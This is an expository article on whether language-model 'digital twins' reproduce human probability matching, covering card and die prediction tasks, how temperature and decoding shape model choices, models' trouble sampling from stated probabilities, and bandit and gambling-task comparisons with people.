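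Zhang and Ma's replication makes it much less likely that the result is a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini. They tested three models from DeepSeek, along with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They instructed each model to answer strictly from the persona and didn't ask it to write out its reasoning first.

They also left the temperature at each provider's default instead of lowering it to zero. Default settings usually let a model give a less probable answer now and then. If twins had maximised in the first study only because a temperature of zero suppressed a substantial chance of guessing 2, some of that variation should have appeared here, but five of the six models showed none.

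DeepSeek V4-Flash was the exception. Zhang and Ma write in their main text that all the models maximised, but in their supplementary results, about 50 of the 2,058 twins on V4-Flash did not. These exceptions look like noise, because the correlation between the twins' guesses and the people's guesses was only 0.001. If the model had picked up on signs of matching in the personas, the exceptions should have belonged mostly to people who guessed the rarer outcome themselves. The correlation could not have been high with so few exceptions, but it could have been clearly above zero.

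V4-Flash came closest to people on the rest of the survey. It reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects that Zhang and Ma examined, while the other models reproduced between five and seven. A model can therefore show many human biases and still maximise almost every time on this task.

Zhang and Ma compare their twins to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory. The comparison fits the card and die problems well, but in the same survey all six models also reproduced a well-known human error about probability. So the twins' maximising doesn't show that they reason correctly about every problem involving chance.

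In the published version, Toubia and colleagues describe their first results as a lower bound on how well twins may eventually predict people. That may be true of the survey as a whole, but on these two problems other models, including newer ones, did almost no better.

### What the questions ask for

The wording of both problems encourages maximising, but in different ways. In the card problem, the instruction that "you want to earn as much money as possible" replaces any other goals the person might have, such as making the game more interesting or showing a feel for chance.

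"As much money as possible" most naturally means the highest average winnings, but a player might take it as a reason to try for the full $1,000. Ten 1s is the best answer in either case, because maximising also gives the best chance of a perfect score.

The sentence about money may affect a twin more than it affects a person. Toubia and colleagues told the model to stay in character and to follow any instructions in the new question. If the model treats the sentence about money as one of those instructions, ten 1s is the correct response whatever the persona. In that case, a twin that matched would be closer to many of the people in the survey but would fail to follow the instruction.

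The die problem has no stated goal. People first read that they will predict the colour before each roll, but the question is which colour is "most likely to show up". Taken literally, that is a question of fact, so someone who answers "green" for the third roll has made a factual error rather than a poor bet.

A twin would have to get a simple factual question wrong on purpose to imitate a matcher on the die problem, so a correct answer is little evidence of how it would gamble. The card problem is the better test because a person chooses what to predict, and a 2 is a legitimate, if unwise, choice.

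But people read the same wording, and most of them didn't maximise. Fewer people maximised on the die, where the question is most direct, than on the cards. The gap was six percentage points in the first round and seven in the second, about three times what chance alone would typically produce. The problems also differ in their odds, their number of guesses and whether they mention money, so we can't attribute the gap to the question alone. Still, most people named green at least once even when asked directly for the more likely colour.

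This fits Koehler and James's idea of expectation matching. A person may picture four reds and two greens and write that down without paying close attention to the words "most likely", but the models' answers fit the literal question. The wording can therefore help explain the gap between people and twins only if models follow it more closely than people do.

Researchers could test this by leaving out the sentence about wanting money, or by asking people to guess the colour instead of naming the more likely one. If twins then began to vary their answers, the original wording would be partly responsible for the result. Neither Toubia and colleagues nor Zhang and Ma ran this test.

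Another simple change would be to put seven 2s and three 1s in the deck. Toubia and colleagues cite earlier work by Brucks and Toubia showing that the order and labels of options can influence a model's answers too much. Because the more likely option comes first in both problems, a model with a strong preference for first options would look exactly like a maximiser. This seems unlikely to explain the results from all seven models, but the two problems can't rule it out.

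All the guesses were also hypothetical. Participants earned $37 for completing the four waves, whatever they predicted. Larger stakes might have made people think harder, although Koehler and James found no sign in their marble studies that real money reduces matching. A twin that had to learn the odds from results might also behave differently.

### What the personas gave away

The personas contained a lot of evidence about how well each person reasons. The numeracy test, for example, included a well-known problem about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten is the tempting answer. Participants got an average of 5.4 of the eight numeracy questions right. On a separate set of four trick questions, they averaged two.

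People also answered 18 questions about whether they enjoy thinking, including how far they agreed with the statement "I only think as hard as I have to". Since people who avoid tempting wrong answers are also more likely to choose the more probable colour in prediction games, a model could in principle have used these answers to decide which twins should match.

To do so, the model would first have to notice that ten cents is wrong, because the researchers hadn't added test scores. It would then have to conclude that the person tends to accept the first answer that comes to mind, and connect this habit with probability matching. Finally, it would have to write down a set of guesses that it could easily improve. The model didn't complete all four steps for any of the 2,058 people, and the results don't show which steps failed.

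Some correct test answers are also evidence of general numerical skill, but not necessarily of a tendency to maximise. For example, one numeracy question asks how many times a fair die will come up even in 1,000 rolls. A person who correctly answers 500 has shown that they can forecast the total for a long series of rolls. According to Koehler and James, this kind of forecast leads people to match.

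Even a model that made perfect use of the test answers couldn't have reliably identified the matchers, so it would be unreasonable to criticise the twins for failing to pick out exactly the right people. In West and Stanovich's student studies, maximisers scored only slightly higher than matchers on the college entrance test. If the same gap in ability held between the people who maximised on the cards in this survey and those who didn't, and scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average would have about a 45% chance of maximising, compared with about 28% for someone one standard deviation below it.

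But the same estimate makes their uniform answer more puzzling, because maximising is the less likely strategy even for the stronger of these two people. If each twin followed its person's more likely strategy, most twins would not maximise. The models also can't have been copying the typical person in the survey, who didn't maximise on either problem.

But a model that answers without reasoning first doesn't have to choose a strategy. It writes one guess at a time, and for most of the ten shuffles, 1 is the more likely guess even from a person who matches.

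## How a model's probabilities become a run of choices

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate program then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete.

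*Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the picking step as a fixed rule that combines the model's probabilities with a random number between 0 and 1. If "1" has a probability of 70% and "2" has 30%, the program can pick "1" whenever the random number is below 0.7 and "2" otherwise. The random number is generated outside the model and is the only source of chance in the answer. The program can also skip the random number and always pick the most probable token, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls greedy decoding.

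A model's probabilities are for the next word of the text, not the next card in the deck. A model could correctly estimate a 70% chance of drawing a 1 and still give the word "1" a probability of 99.9%, because nearly every good answer to the card problem has a 1 there.

### What temperature does

Temperature changes the probabilities before the program picks. The program divides every score by the temperature *T* and only then converts the scores into probabilities. With two options, one that has probability *p* at *T* = 1 ends up with

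*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)).

If *p* = 0.7, the formula leaves it at 70% when *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. As *T* approaches 0, the result approaches 100%, which is greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 move the result towards 50%, and it is about 60% at *T* = 2, but no temperature changes which option is more likely.

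If a model's word probabilities equalled the odds in the deck, it would guess 1 about 70% of the time at *T* = 1, which would look like matching. At a temperature of zero, the same model would guess 1 every time, which would look like maximising, even though only the temperature had changed. An experimenter who sees ten 1s at a temperature of zero therefore can't tell what probability the model gave the other answer.

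### Why noise is not matching

A model that samples at 70% earns the same $580 on average as a person who matches, but its individual games look different. Ten independent draws produce exactly seven 1s only 27% of the time, eight or more 38% of the time, and six or fewer 35% of the time. Only about 3% of games consist of ten 1s.

People's guesses fall into a very different pattern, as a comparison with West and Stanovich's card studies shows.

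| Source of the ten guesses | Ten of the likelier card | Exactly seven | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, *p* = 0.7, *T* = 1 | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| Independent draws, *p* = 0.7, *T* = 0.5 | 19% | 14% | 68% |
| Independent draws, *T* close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| West and Stanovich's students | 32% | 63% | 6% |

Changing the temperature can't remove the difference. At a temperature low enough for 32% of games to have ten of the likelier card, only about 7% have exactly seven. The order of the choices doesn't match either. Independent draws at 70% would put the rarer card first in 30% of games, but only 3.3% of the students put it first.

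The students differed mainly in which strategy they followed, and each followed it quite precisely. When a model is sampled independently for each card, every choice is instead drawn at random from its probabilities. Researchers who see a model choose the likelier option 70% of the time therefore need to look at whole sequences before they call it matching.

### Ten guesses in one reply, or ten replies

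Guesses are independent draws only if each comes from a separate query that doesn't include the earlier ones. When a model writes all ten guesses in one reply, each guess becomes part of the text that determines the probabilities for the next. After seven 1s, a model imitating someone who matches could give "2" a probability near 100%.

Sampling within one reply could therefore reproduce the human pattern, at least in principle. At *T* = 1, a model that had learned the students' habits perfectly, but had no information about which student it was imitating, would produce maximisers and exact matchers in the same proportions as the students. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out the 6% who did something else and assumes that the matchers put their three 2s in random places. The first guess is then a 1 with probability 80%. Each further 1 in an unbroken run makes it more likely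 that the student is a maximiser, and after seven 1s the next guess is a 1 with probability 98%.

At a temperature of zero, however, the same model would write ten 1s every time, because 1 is the more probable guess at every step. Matchers outnumber maximisers two to one, but their answers are spread over the 120 ways to arrange seven 1s and three 2s. Each arrangement therefore accounts for only about half a per cent of the students, while a third of them wrote ten 1s. Always taking the most probable word can thus make a population of mostly matchers look as if everybody maximises.

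That could have explained the first digital-twin result, but it doesn't fit Zhang and Ma's replication at default temperatures, where five of the six models never varied. At *T* = 1 the imaginary model would write something other than ten 1s in about two replies out of three. Some defaults are below 1, which would reduce the variation without removing it. The five models' probabilities must therefore have been much more lopsided than the human mix.

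### An early test on GPT-4o mini

Zaroukian looked directly for probability matching in *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in November 2024. Newer models have long since outperformed it, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Each prompt described 100 flips of a coin, or 100 draws from a bag of black and white balls, in which one outcome had come up 70 times. Half of the prompts gave only the totals and half listed every result. The model then predicted either the next outcome or the next ten. Zaroukian also varied which outcome was more common and ran each of the 16 versions 20 times, for a total of 320 responses.

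When the model predicted a single outcome, it almost always chose the common one. When it predicted ten, it chose the common one 81% of the time for the coin and 84% for the balls. If it had made each of the ten predictions the way it made the single one, the rate would have been close to 100%. Asking for a sequence evidently changed the model's predictions, as it does with people.

Zaroukian concludes that the model neither clearly matched nor maximised. But an average of 81% fits several patterns. The model could have written eight heads and two tails nearly every time, or it could have maximised in 37% of its replies and matched exactly in the rest. Only the counts for individual replies would show which pattern it followed, and Zaroukian reports averages.

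The model was also bad at counting. Given a list of results, it usually summarised them before predicting, and its summaries were wrong. In one case it counted 62 black balls and 48 white ones, which makes 110 draws instead of 100. Such errors could lead a model to match the wrong proportions or maximise on the wrong colour. But replies did not differ significantly overall between lists and totals, so miscounting can't be the main reason for the 81%.

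The prompts never mentioned money or said that correct predictions were the goal. "Predict the outcome of the next 10 flips" could be a request for a realistic-looking sequence, which would contain some tails. That reading is much less natural for the card problem, which has a sentence about money. This difference in wording could explain some of the contrast between GPT-4o mini's mixed answers and the twins' uniform ones, apart from the change of model.

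### Telling models to mix

A model has no reason to spread its guesses across the options in the card game. Other researchers have told models to spread their guesses, so we can check whether a model that always picks the likelier option is able to do otherwise.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability and the other with the remaining probability, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. The models had no opponent and no prize, so they only had to follow the instruction. Foster started a new conversation for each decision and varied the letters and their order to cancel out any preference for one of them.

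The table shows how often each model chose the less likely letter when the two probabilities were unequal. A model that followed the instruction exactly would choose it 17.3% of the time. Foster tested immediate answers only on the three models he could run on his own hardware.

| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Reasoning, with past choices shown | Reasoning, with random numbers available |
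|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.7% | 0% | 9.1% | 17.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 37.8% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 0% | 0.5% | 18.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 0.6% | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 0% | 1.8% | 17.5% |

When Gemma 4 answered immediately, it chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its replies at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Foster calls this the opposite of people's tendency to match. Zhang and Ma used a version of Gemma 4 31B as one of the models for their twins. If that version behaves the same way on the card problem, a higher temperature would have made no difference to those twins.

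Qwen3.8's average was close to the right one because its errors in opposite directions offset each other. It chose a letter with a stated probability of one third about 31% of the time, but a letter with a stated probability of 1% about 18% of the time. Nemotron favoured whichever letter the instruction named first, and chose it in 56% of replies even when that letter's stated probability was 1%.

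Reasoning made the choices less varied. The models often imagined a random event, such as a die roll, as they reasoned. A keyword search found an imagined outcome in about 65% of Gemma 4's replies and 82% of Nemotron's. Yet Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter. Imagining a roll adds no new randomness, and the model seems to imagine a result that leads to the more likely letter.

### How lopsided the probabilities are

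Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the probabilities behind such choices. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected only which letter the model repeated.

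The score for A was 14.75 points above the score for B. At temperature *T*, a gap of *g* points gives odds of *e*^(*g*/*T*) to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring option, so the odds against B were about 2.5 million to 1 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 2, the highest setting that OpenAI allows, they would still be about 1,600 to 1. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a gap of only 0.85 points at *T* = 1, so a gap of 14.75 points would need a temperature of about 17 to produce them. The gap was only 6.5 points when the model wasn't told to give B 30% of the time, so the instruction made B less likely.

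Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found a similar pattern in eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to output "1" with a given probability. The models almost never did so when that probability was just below 50%, and almost always did when it was just above. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made practically no difference.

Yang and Zhang also tested for biases toward particular words and positions. At even odds, Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, averaged over both orders of the two words. With other pairs, such as "cat" and "dog", it tended to choose whichever word came first. When they lowered the stated probability of the first word to 49%, it chose the second word every time, whatever the pair. This one-point change overrode both biases, which makes it less plausible that the twins maximised only because the likelier option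 came first.

The failure isn't quite universal. When Jang and colleagues also gave newer models the 70–30 instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the likelier answer every time and Gemini 3 Flash 99% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B gave it 83% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 77%. GPT-5.4 did worse on other targets, giving the same number 46% of the time when it had to choose evenly among five. GPT-6 Luna, which is newer still, almost never chose the less likely letter in Foster's task, though Foster had it reason first.

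In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 kinds of random number, including a coin weighted to land on one side 70% of the time. Each model supplied 1,000 values in separate calls. Of the 165 combinations of model and target, only one model's coin flips passed a statistical test. Eight of the other models missed the coin's 70% target by at least 27 percentage points, about the error from giving the likelier side every time.

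Models can work out the right probabilities and still fail to choose in proportion to them. Yang and Zhang gave five models a genetics problem in which a fragment of genetic material fits two genes equally well and the analyst wants the totals to reflect how active each gene is. The right policy is to assign such fragments to gene A 40% of the time. The models worked this out in every run and then almost never answered A. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) sums up the problem by saying that a model "can describe probability, but cannot enact it". *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) reached much the same conclusion about earlier models.

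### Lists and quotas

The same models do far better when they write many values in one reply. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 answers in a 70 to 30 ratio, and the lists came within about five percentage points of the target. When they asked for a list of one, the model went back to giving A every time. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, all 11 models came within 16 points of the coin's target when they wrote 1,000 values in one reply.

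But the lists are not random, since GPT-4o put its 20 answers in the same order in each of ten separate lists. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) reports that samples from one reply have better overall proportions than samples from separate replies, but are sometimes strongly correlated with each other. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), some generated samples fit the target even more closely than real random draws would. This is a warning sign, because real draws should miss the target by a certain amount.

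Yang and Zhang found that when they asked for two decisions in one reply, the first was almost always the likelier option, and the second was often the other option, to compensate. With ten decisions and a 15% target for "1", most models gave exactly one "1" in most replies, where independent draws would often have given none, two or three.

This is close to what human matchers do. They also start with the more likely option and fill a quota, and their sequences vary too little from one to the next. The resemblance is only in the pattern of guesses, because the models had been told to produce those proportions, while people produce them when trying to win.

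Foster got a similar effect across separate calls by showing models a record of their earlier choices. When a letter's stated probability was one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 runs, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would give exactly three in about 12 of the 48 runs. The other four models mostly kept choosing the likelier letter even when shown the record. At even odds, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions at least 80% of the time, so an observer could usually predict each choice from the one before.

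### Random numbers from outside

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. They used it in nearly every decision. They almost always chose the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability, or applied an equivalent rule. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual choices fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, which is about the gap expected from chance alone.

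Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, got similar results by putting a random number in the prompt. Of the six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model they tested, all but the two smallest could use the number to choose evenly among ten digits. When models had to invent the starting number themselves, they again favoured their usual digits. Letting models write and run code helped only if the code started from a different number each time, which it often didn't.

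So the models can carry out a mixed strategy when they have a source of randomness, but they can be easy to exploit without one. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random. If the guard is equally likely to inspect each server, an attacker who knows the guard's habits succeeds 75% of the time. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, such an attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time.

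### What this means for the twins

Always choosing the more likely option is a mistake in Foster's task but the best strategy in the card game. Several models do it in both, so choosing 1 all ten times in the card game is weak evidence that a model has compared the strategies and found the better one.

However, an inability to mix can't be the whole explanation. The card problem asks for all ten guesses at once, and models can easily write seven of one thing and three of another in a single reply, so a twin could have matched exactly without any randomness.

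Randomness matters more for the differences between twins. Each twin answers in its own call. If the persona gives the model no usable clue about a person's strategy, about 36% of the calls should produce a maximiser. The model must therefore vary its answer from call to call in the right proportion, and most models failed to do this in these tests. The problem also affects ordinary survey questions. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o opinion questions with short personas, repeating each of 100 combinations of question and persona 50 times. The answer never changed in 57 of the combinations.

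This could explain why the twins agree with one another, but not why they all chose ten 1s. A model that gives every twin the same answer could just as easily have given seven 1s and three 2s, and then every twin would have shown probability matching.

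## Choices learned from feedback

The digital twins made all their guesses before seeing any results. In most of the older matching experiments, people learned from the result of each guess. A model that maximises without feedback might not do so when it has to learn this way, because it first has to work out which option is better.

### How a model plays a repeated game

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the experimenter has to include the history of the game in each prompt. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, cast the model as a space explorer who looks for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each prompt lists where the explorer went on earlier trips and whether the explorer found 100 coins or nothing each time. The model answers with a single letter, then a program draws the outcome and adds it to the list.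 This repeats until the model has made 100 trips.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared two ways of giving a model the history of the game. In one, the game ran as a continuing chat, with earlier results further up in the conversation. In the other, every new prompt also contained a complete record of past choices and payoffs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) covers models that read a finished history instead of creating one through their own choices.

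To see whether a player learns, researchers divide the game into blocks and calculate the maximising rate, the share of choices that went to the better-paying option, in each block. If the rate rises from block to block, the players are learning. Horowitz and Plonsky used five blocks of 20 trials. With 40 copies of a model playing, each block contains 800 choices, so 600 choices of the better option give a rate of 75%.

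### Copying the last winner

Horowitz and Plonsky tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, on four games of 100 trials each. They also recruited 110 people, who each played one game. The games did not reveal the payoffs in advance, but after every choice they showed what both options had paid. The table gives the maximising rate over the whole game. In the table, "usually" means 90% of the time, and in the last two games each option pays on half of the trials.

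| The two options | Better option | People | Gemini, chat | Gemini, full record | GPT-4o mini, chat | GPT-4o mini, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, or usually +1 but sometimes −10 | The sure 0 | 29% | 15% | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| Always 0, or usually −1 but sometimes +10 | The gamble | 28% | 14% | 16% | 49% | 33% |
| 6 or 8, paying on the same trials | 8 | 91% | 67% | 96% | 59% | 77% |
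| 6 or 9, paying on opposite trials | 9 | 65% | 50% | 61% | 51% | 53% |

On average, the models had the same weaknesses as people. Both mostly chose as if the rare −10 or +10 hardly mattered, and both chose the better option more often when it never lost a trial than when it lost half of them. But the models' choices depended much more on the latest result. Horowitz and Plonsky compared every choice with a pure recency rule, which always picks the option that paid more on the previous trial. The rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, and 67% of people's.

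The gap is wider than these averages show, because some choices match the rule by chance. In the first game, the gamble pays more on 90% of trials, so the rule picks it 90% of the time. A player who chose the gamble on a random 71% of trials, as often as people did, would agree with the rule 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1 = 67% of the time, which is how often people agreed with it. GPT-4o mini with the full record would agree with the rule 82% of the time by chance, but it agreed 98% of the time.

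A player who always picks the option that won last time ends up matching, as in the São Paulo model. In the fourth game, both models in the chat format followed this rule in almost every choice, so they picked each option about half the time. They earned about 3.75 points a trial, while always choosing the better option would have earned 4.5. These two models therefore did match when they had to learn the payoffs, but without planning a sequence or filling a quota.

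GPT-4o mini mostly alternated between the two options in the second game. This process was even cruder, although the resulting 49% looks like the best result in that row. In the chat format, 92% of the model's choices fitted a rule called win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a positive payoff and switches otherwise. Positive payoffs are rare in this game, so the rule switches almost every time and picks the gamble on about 53% of trials.

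Neither model reacted to surprises as people did. People behaved most as if they had forgotten a rare event three trials after it happened, and then increasingly as if it were due again. The models reacted strongly on the next trial, but the effect had almost gone by the trial after that. People who had just chosen the sure 0 were also more likely to switch to the gamble if the gamble had produced a −10 than if it had produced a +1 (58% against 48%). No version of either model showed this odd response.

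In the third and fourth games, people did most of their learning early, Gemini with the full record improved steadily throughout, and the other versions' maximising rates stayed roughly flat. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that next-word prediction causes the recency habit, since the latest message usually matters most in a conversation. If that were the whole explanation, other models given a history of results should have the same habit, but some behave quite differently.

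### Settling on one arm

A bandit is a game in which each option, or arm, pays out at its own unknown rate, and the player sees only the payoff of the arm they choose. Players must balance exploration, which means trying arms to learn how well they pay, against exploitation, which means choosing the arm that looks best so far. People can learn a simple bandit quickly. In a two-button version in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), participants started at chance and were choosing the better button about 85% of the time by the tenth trial.

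Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 through their planet game, a two-armed bandit, 200 times for each combination of payoffs and sampling settings. When X yielded gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models at a temperature of zero chose X on 95–98% of trips. Someone who divided their trips 75 to 25 would find gold about 62 times in 100, while GPT-4.1 found it 73 times and Gemini 74.

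The 95–98% probably overstates how well these models learn. They almost always visited X first, and X was always the better planet in this condition, so a model that chose X every time out of habit would have scored 100%. A version with Y as the better planet would have shown whether the models were learning or just repeating X.

The habit is easier to see in the other condition, where both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. People in an earlier experiment divided their choices about evenly, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between players. DeepSeek's average was also 50% at one setting, but its standard deviation was 45 points, close to the maximum possible, because in most runs it chose one planet nearly every time. At a temperature of zero, 90–97% of runs, depending on the model, made at least four fifths of their trips to the same planet. The models lost nothing by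 this, because the planets were equally good, but their trips had provided too little evidence to show that.

These models didn't copy the last winner either. At a temperature of zero, with equal payoffs, they switched planets after only 3–9% of failed trips. This may be because Horowitz and Plonsky showed players both payoffs, so players always had a recent winner to copy, whereas a failed trip to planet X doesn't show what planet Y would have yielded. The models and prompts also differed, so the cause is unclear.

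To explain the stubbornness, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning rule to the choices. Each planet has a value *V*, which starts at zero. After a visit, *V* moves part of the way towards the result, which counts as 1 for gold and 0 for nothing. The gap between the two planets' values sets the probability of choosing X through the same formula as in the São Paulo model, with *τ* in place of *θ*. A higher *τ* makes the choice more predictable. Almost all the estimates of *τ* were just below 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They attribute this to very predictable choices rather than to the limit.

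The limit probably does matter, though. With equal payoffs, the value of a planet that the model keeps visiting stays around 0.25. If the other planet's value is still zero, the rule with *τ* = 5 repeats the choice only about 78% of the time, far less often than the models did. Either the true *τ* was much higher, or the models tended to repeat their choices whatever the results. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices to the rule in future work.

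Raising the temperature made choices less predictable without producing sensible exploration. At a temperature of 2, Gemini's share of trips to the better planet fell to 65%. It left a planet after about half of its failures, but also after about a third of its successes.

Newer models have similar problems in harder tasks. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on problems that require searching for a good solution. The models settled too early on poor solutions, did worse than simple search methods and gained little from extra attempts. They improved when the researchers split the attempts into independent runs or gave the models regular summaries of what had happened.

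In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models repeatedly chose which of two other agents to give a task to. They often committed to one after a few noisy results. The standard upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to options it has tried less often, kept testing both. Early commitment can look like maximising if the model happens to commit to the better agent, but otherwise the model keeps choosing the worse one.

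### Longer memories than people's

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found another way that models learn differently from people. They gave three psychological tests to five models and 360 people, mostly young students in China, with 120 people taking each test. The models had to write a reason before every choice.

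One test was the Iowa Gambling Task, a four-armed bandit in which players draw from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks give large rewards but larger losses in the long run, while the other two give smaller rewards but a net gain. In the last ten rounds, people chose the good decks 62% of the time and GPT-4o chose them 71% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini reached 96–97%.

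The two good decks have the same average payoff, so any mixture of them maximises the expected payoff. People drew from them about equally often. Claude drew from the one with rarer penalties 88% of the time, and o4-mini drew from the other 80% of the time. A simulation using either model would poorly predict how people choose between the good decks and would overstate how often they avoid the bad ones.

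Li and colleagues fitted running scores much like those in the São Paulo ball study, multiplying every deck's score by *A* each round. The average *A* was 0.71 for people, so a result lost half its influence in about two rounds. For the models, *A* ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, so this took between about 5 and 53 rounds. In this formula, people's lower *A* means that they weighted recent and past outcomes less evenly than the models did, although Li and colleagues write the opposite.

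A second parameter, choice consistency, measures how strictly a player follows the scores. It averaged 0.41 for people and Gemini, 0.52 for DeepSeek, 0.69 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.90 for o4-mini. Gemini still chose the good decks 96% of the time, which its long memory helps to explain. If a deck pays the same amount every round, its score levels off at only about 3.4 times that payoff for a player with *A* = 0.71, but is still growing when the game ends for a player with *A* = 0.99. The gaps between the decks' scores can then become so large that even a player with fairly low choice consistency nearly always picks the deck with the highest score.

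### Known odds with feedback

Li and colleagues' version of the Cambridge Gambling Task is closer to the card problem, because players can see the odds. A coin lies under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, in ratios from 9:1 to 6:4. In each of 64 rounds, the player picks a colour, bets part of their points on it and learns the result. According to the instructions, the coin's position is random and independent in every round.

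All five models chose the more common colour almost every time, whatever the proportions. People did so less reliably, especially when the split was 6 to 4. The researchers summarise this with a probability-distortion parameter *α*. If *r* is the share of red boxes and the player has no preference for either colour, the fitted probability of choosing red is

*r*^*α* / (*r*^*α* + (1 − *r*)^*α*).

When *α* is 1, this equals *r*, so the player matches exactly. As *α* increases, the player approaches maximising. People's average *α* was 2.9, and a player with that value would choose the common colour 92% of the time with a 7 to 3 split and 77% with 6 to 4. The models' averages were between 4.3 and 5.0, which give about 97–99% for the 7 to 3 split and 85–88% for 6 to 4.

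Li and colleagues interpret the high values as a distorted view of the odds, in which likely events seem even more likely than they are. But a player who knew the odds perfectly and always picked the better colour, which is the best strategy, would get the same high values. The formula also underestimates how often the models maximised at 6 to 4, perhaps because the fitting procedure capped *α* at 5.

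The models were worse at deciding how much to bet than at choosing a colour. People raised their bets as the odds improved, but the models mostly didn't. DeepSeek and o4-mini bet around 90% of their points at every split, close to the 95% that maximises the expected score. Gemini chose the right colour almost every time but usually bet less than 30% and finished with a lower score than people. A separate choice-consistency parameter for bets averaged 16 for people, 49 for o4-mini, 125 for DeepSeek and 6–7 for the other three models.

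### Similar scores, different exploration

*Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* compares models with people and standard algorithms on two bandit tasks. In the simpler one, 45 people had played 20 games of ten rounds with two slot machines. In the harder one, 31 men had played 300 rounds with four machines whose payoffs drifted. The prompts, which Zhang et al. give in the paper's *Online Appendix*, told each model that it was "a real human agent" trying to earn as much as possible.

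When choosing between two machines, people picked the one that looked better 89% of the time, and the models did so 84–96% of the time. Zhang et al. also measured regret, the points lost compared with always choosing the best machine. People lost 11.3 on average. DeepSeek-V3 lost 10.9 when it answered immediately but 16.6 when it could think aloud first. Exploration increased with thinking, and exploring more loses points when a game lasts only ten rounds.

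Thinking improved the models' choices among four machines whose payoffs drifted. DeepSeek-V3's regret fell from 3,089 to 1,678 when it thought aloud, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 1,532, almost the same as people's 1,509. However, the fitted estimates suggest that R1 used a different strategy from people. The measure of directed exploration is positive when a player favours machines whose current payoff is uncertain. It was 0.9 for people, −2.5 for R1 and negative for every other model.

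A negative estimate could mean that a player fails to go back and check for changes, not that it never explores. UCB also gets a negative estimate on the four machines, even though it is designed to add a bonus for uncertainty. That bonus depends on how often UCB has tried a machine, while the fitted measure also treats a machine as more uncertain the longer it goes unvisited.

The published paper concludes that models which think first explore about as much as people do when choosing between two machines. This is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose directed-exploration estimate was 1.1, the same as people's. But estimates for other models that thought first ranged from 0.1 for GPT-4o mini to 3.6 for R1, so the conclusion is too general.

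*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gives another example of a misleading resemblance, from a fishing game in which players could keep filling one net or abandon it for a better option. Qwen3 32B stuck with its current goal about as much as people did, but apparently because it was generally worse at the game. When GPT-5 switched, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as people did, but it switched less readily and filled fewer nets.

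A model that reproduces the average person's learning may not reproduce the differences between people. In Zhang et al.'s four-machine game, the estimated standard deviation of directed exploration was 0.85 between people, but no more than about 0.3 between runs of any one model. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) also found that agents running the same model with the same prompt varied very little in a repeated game.

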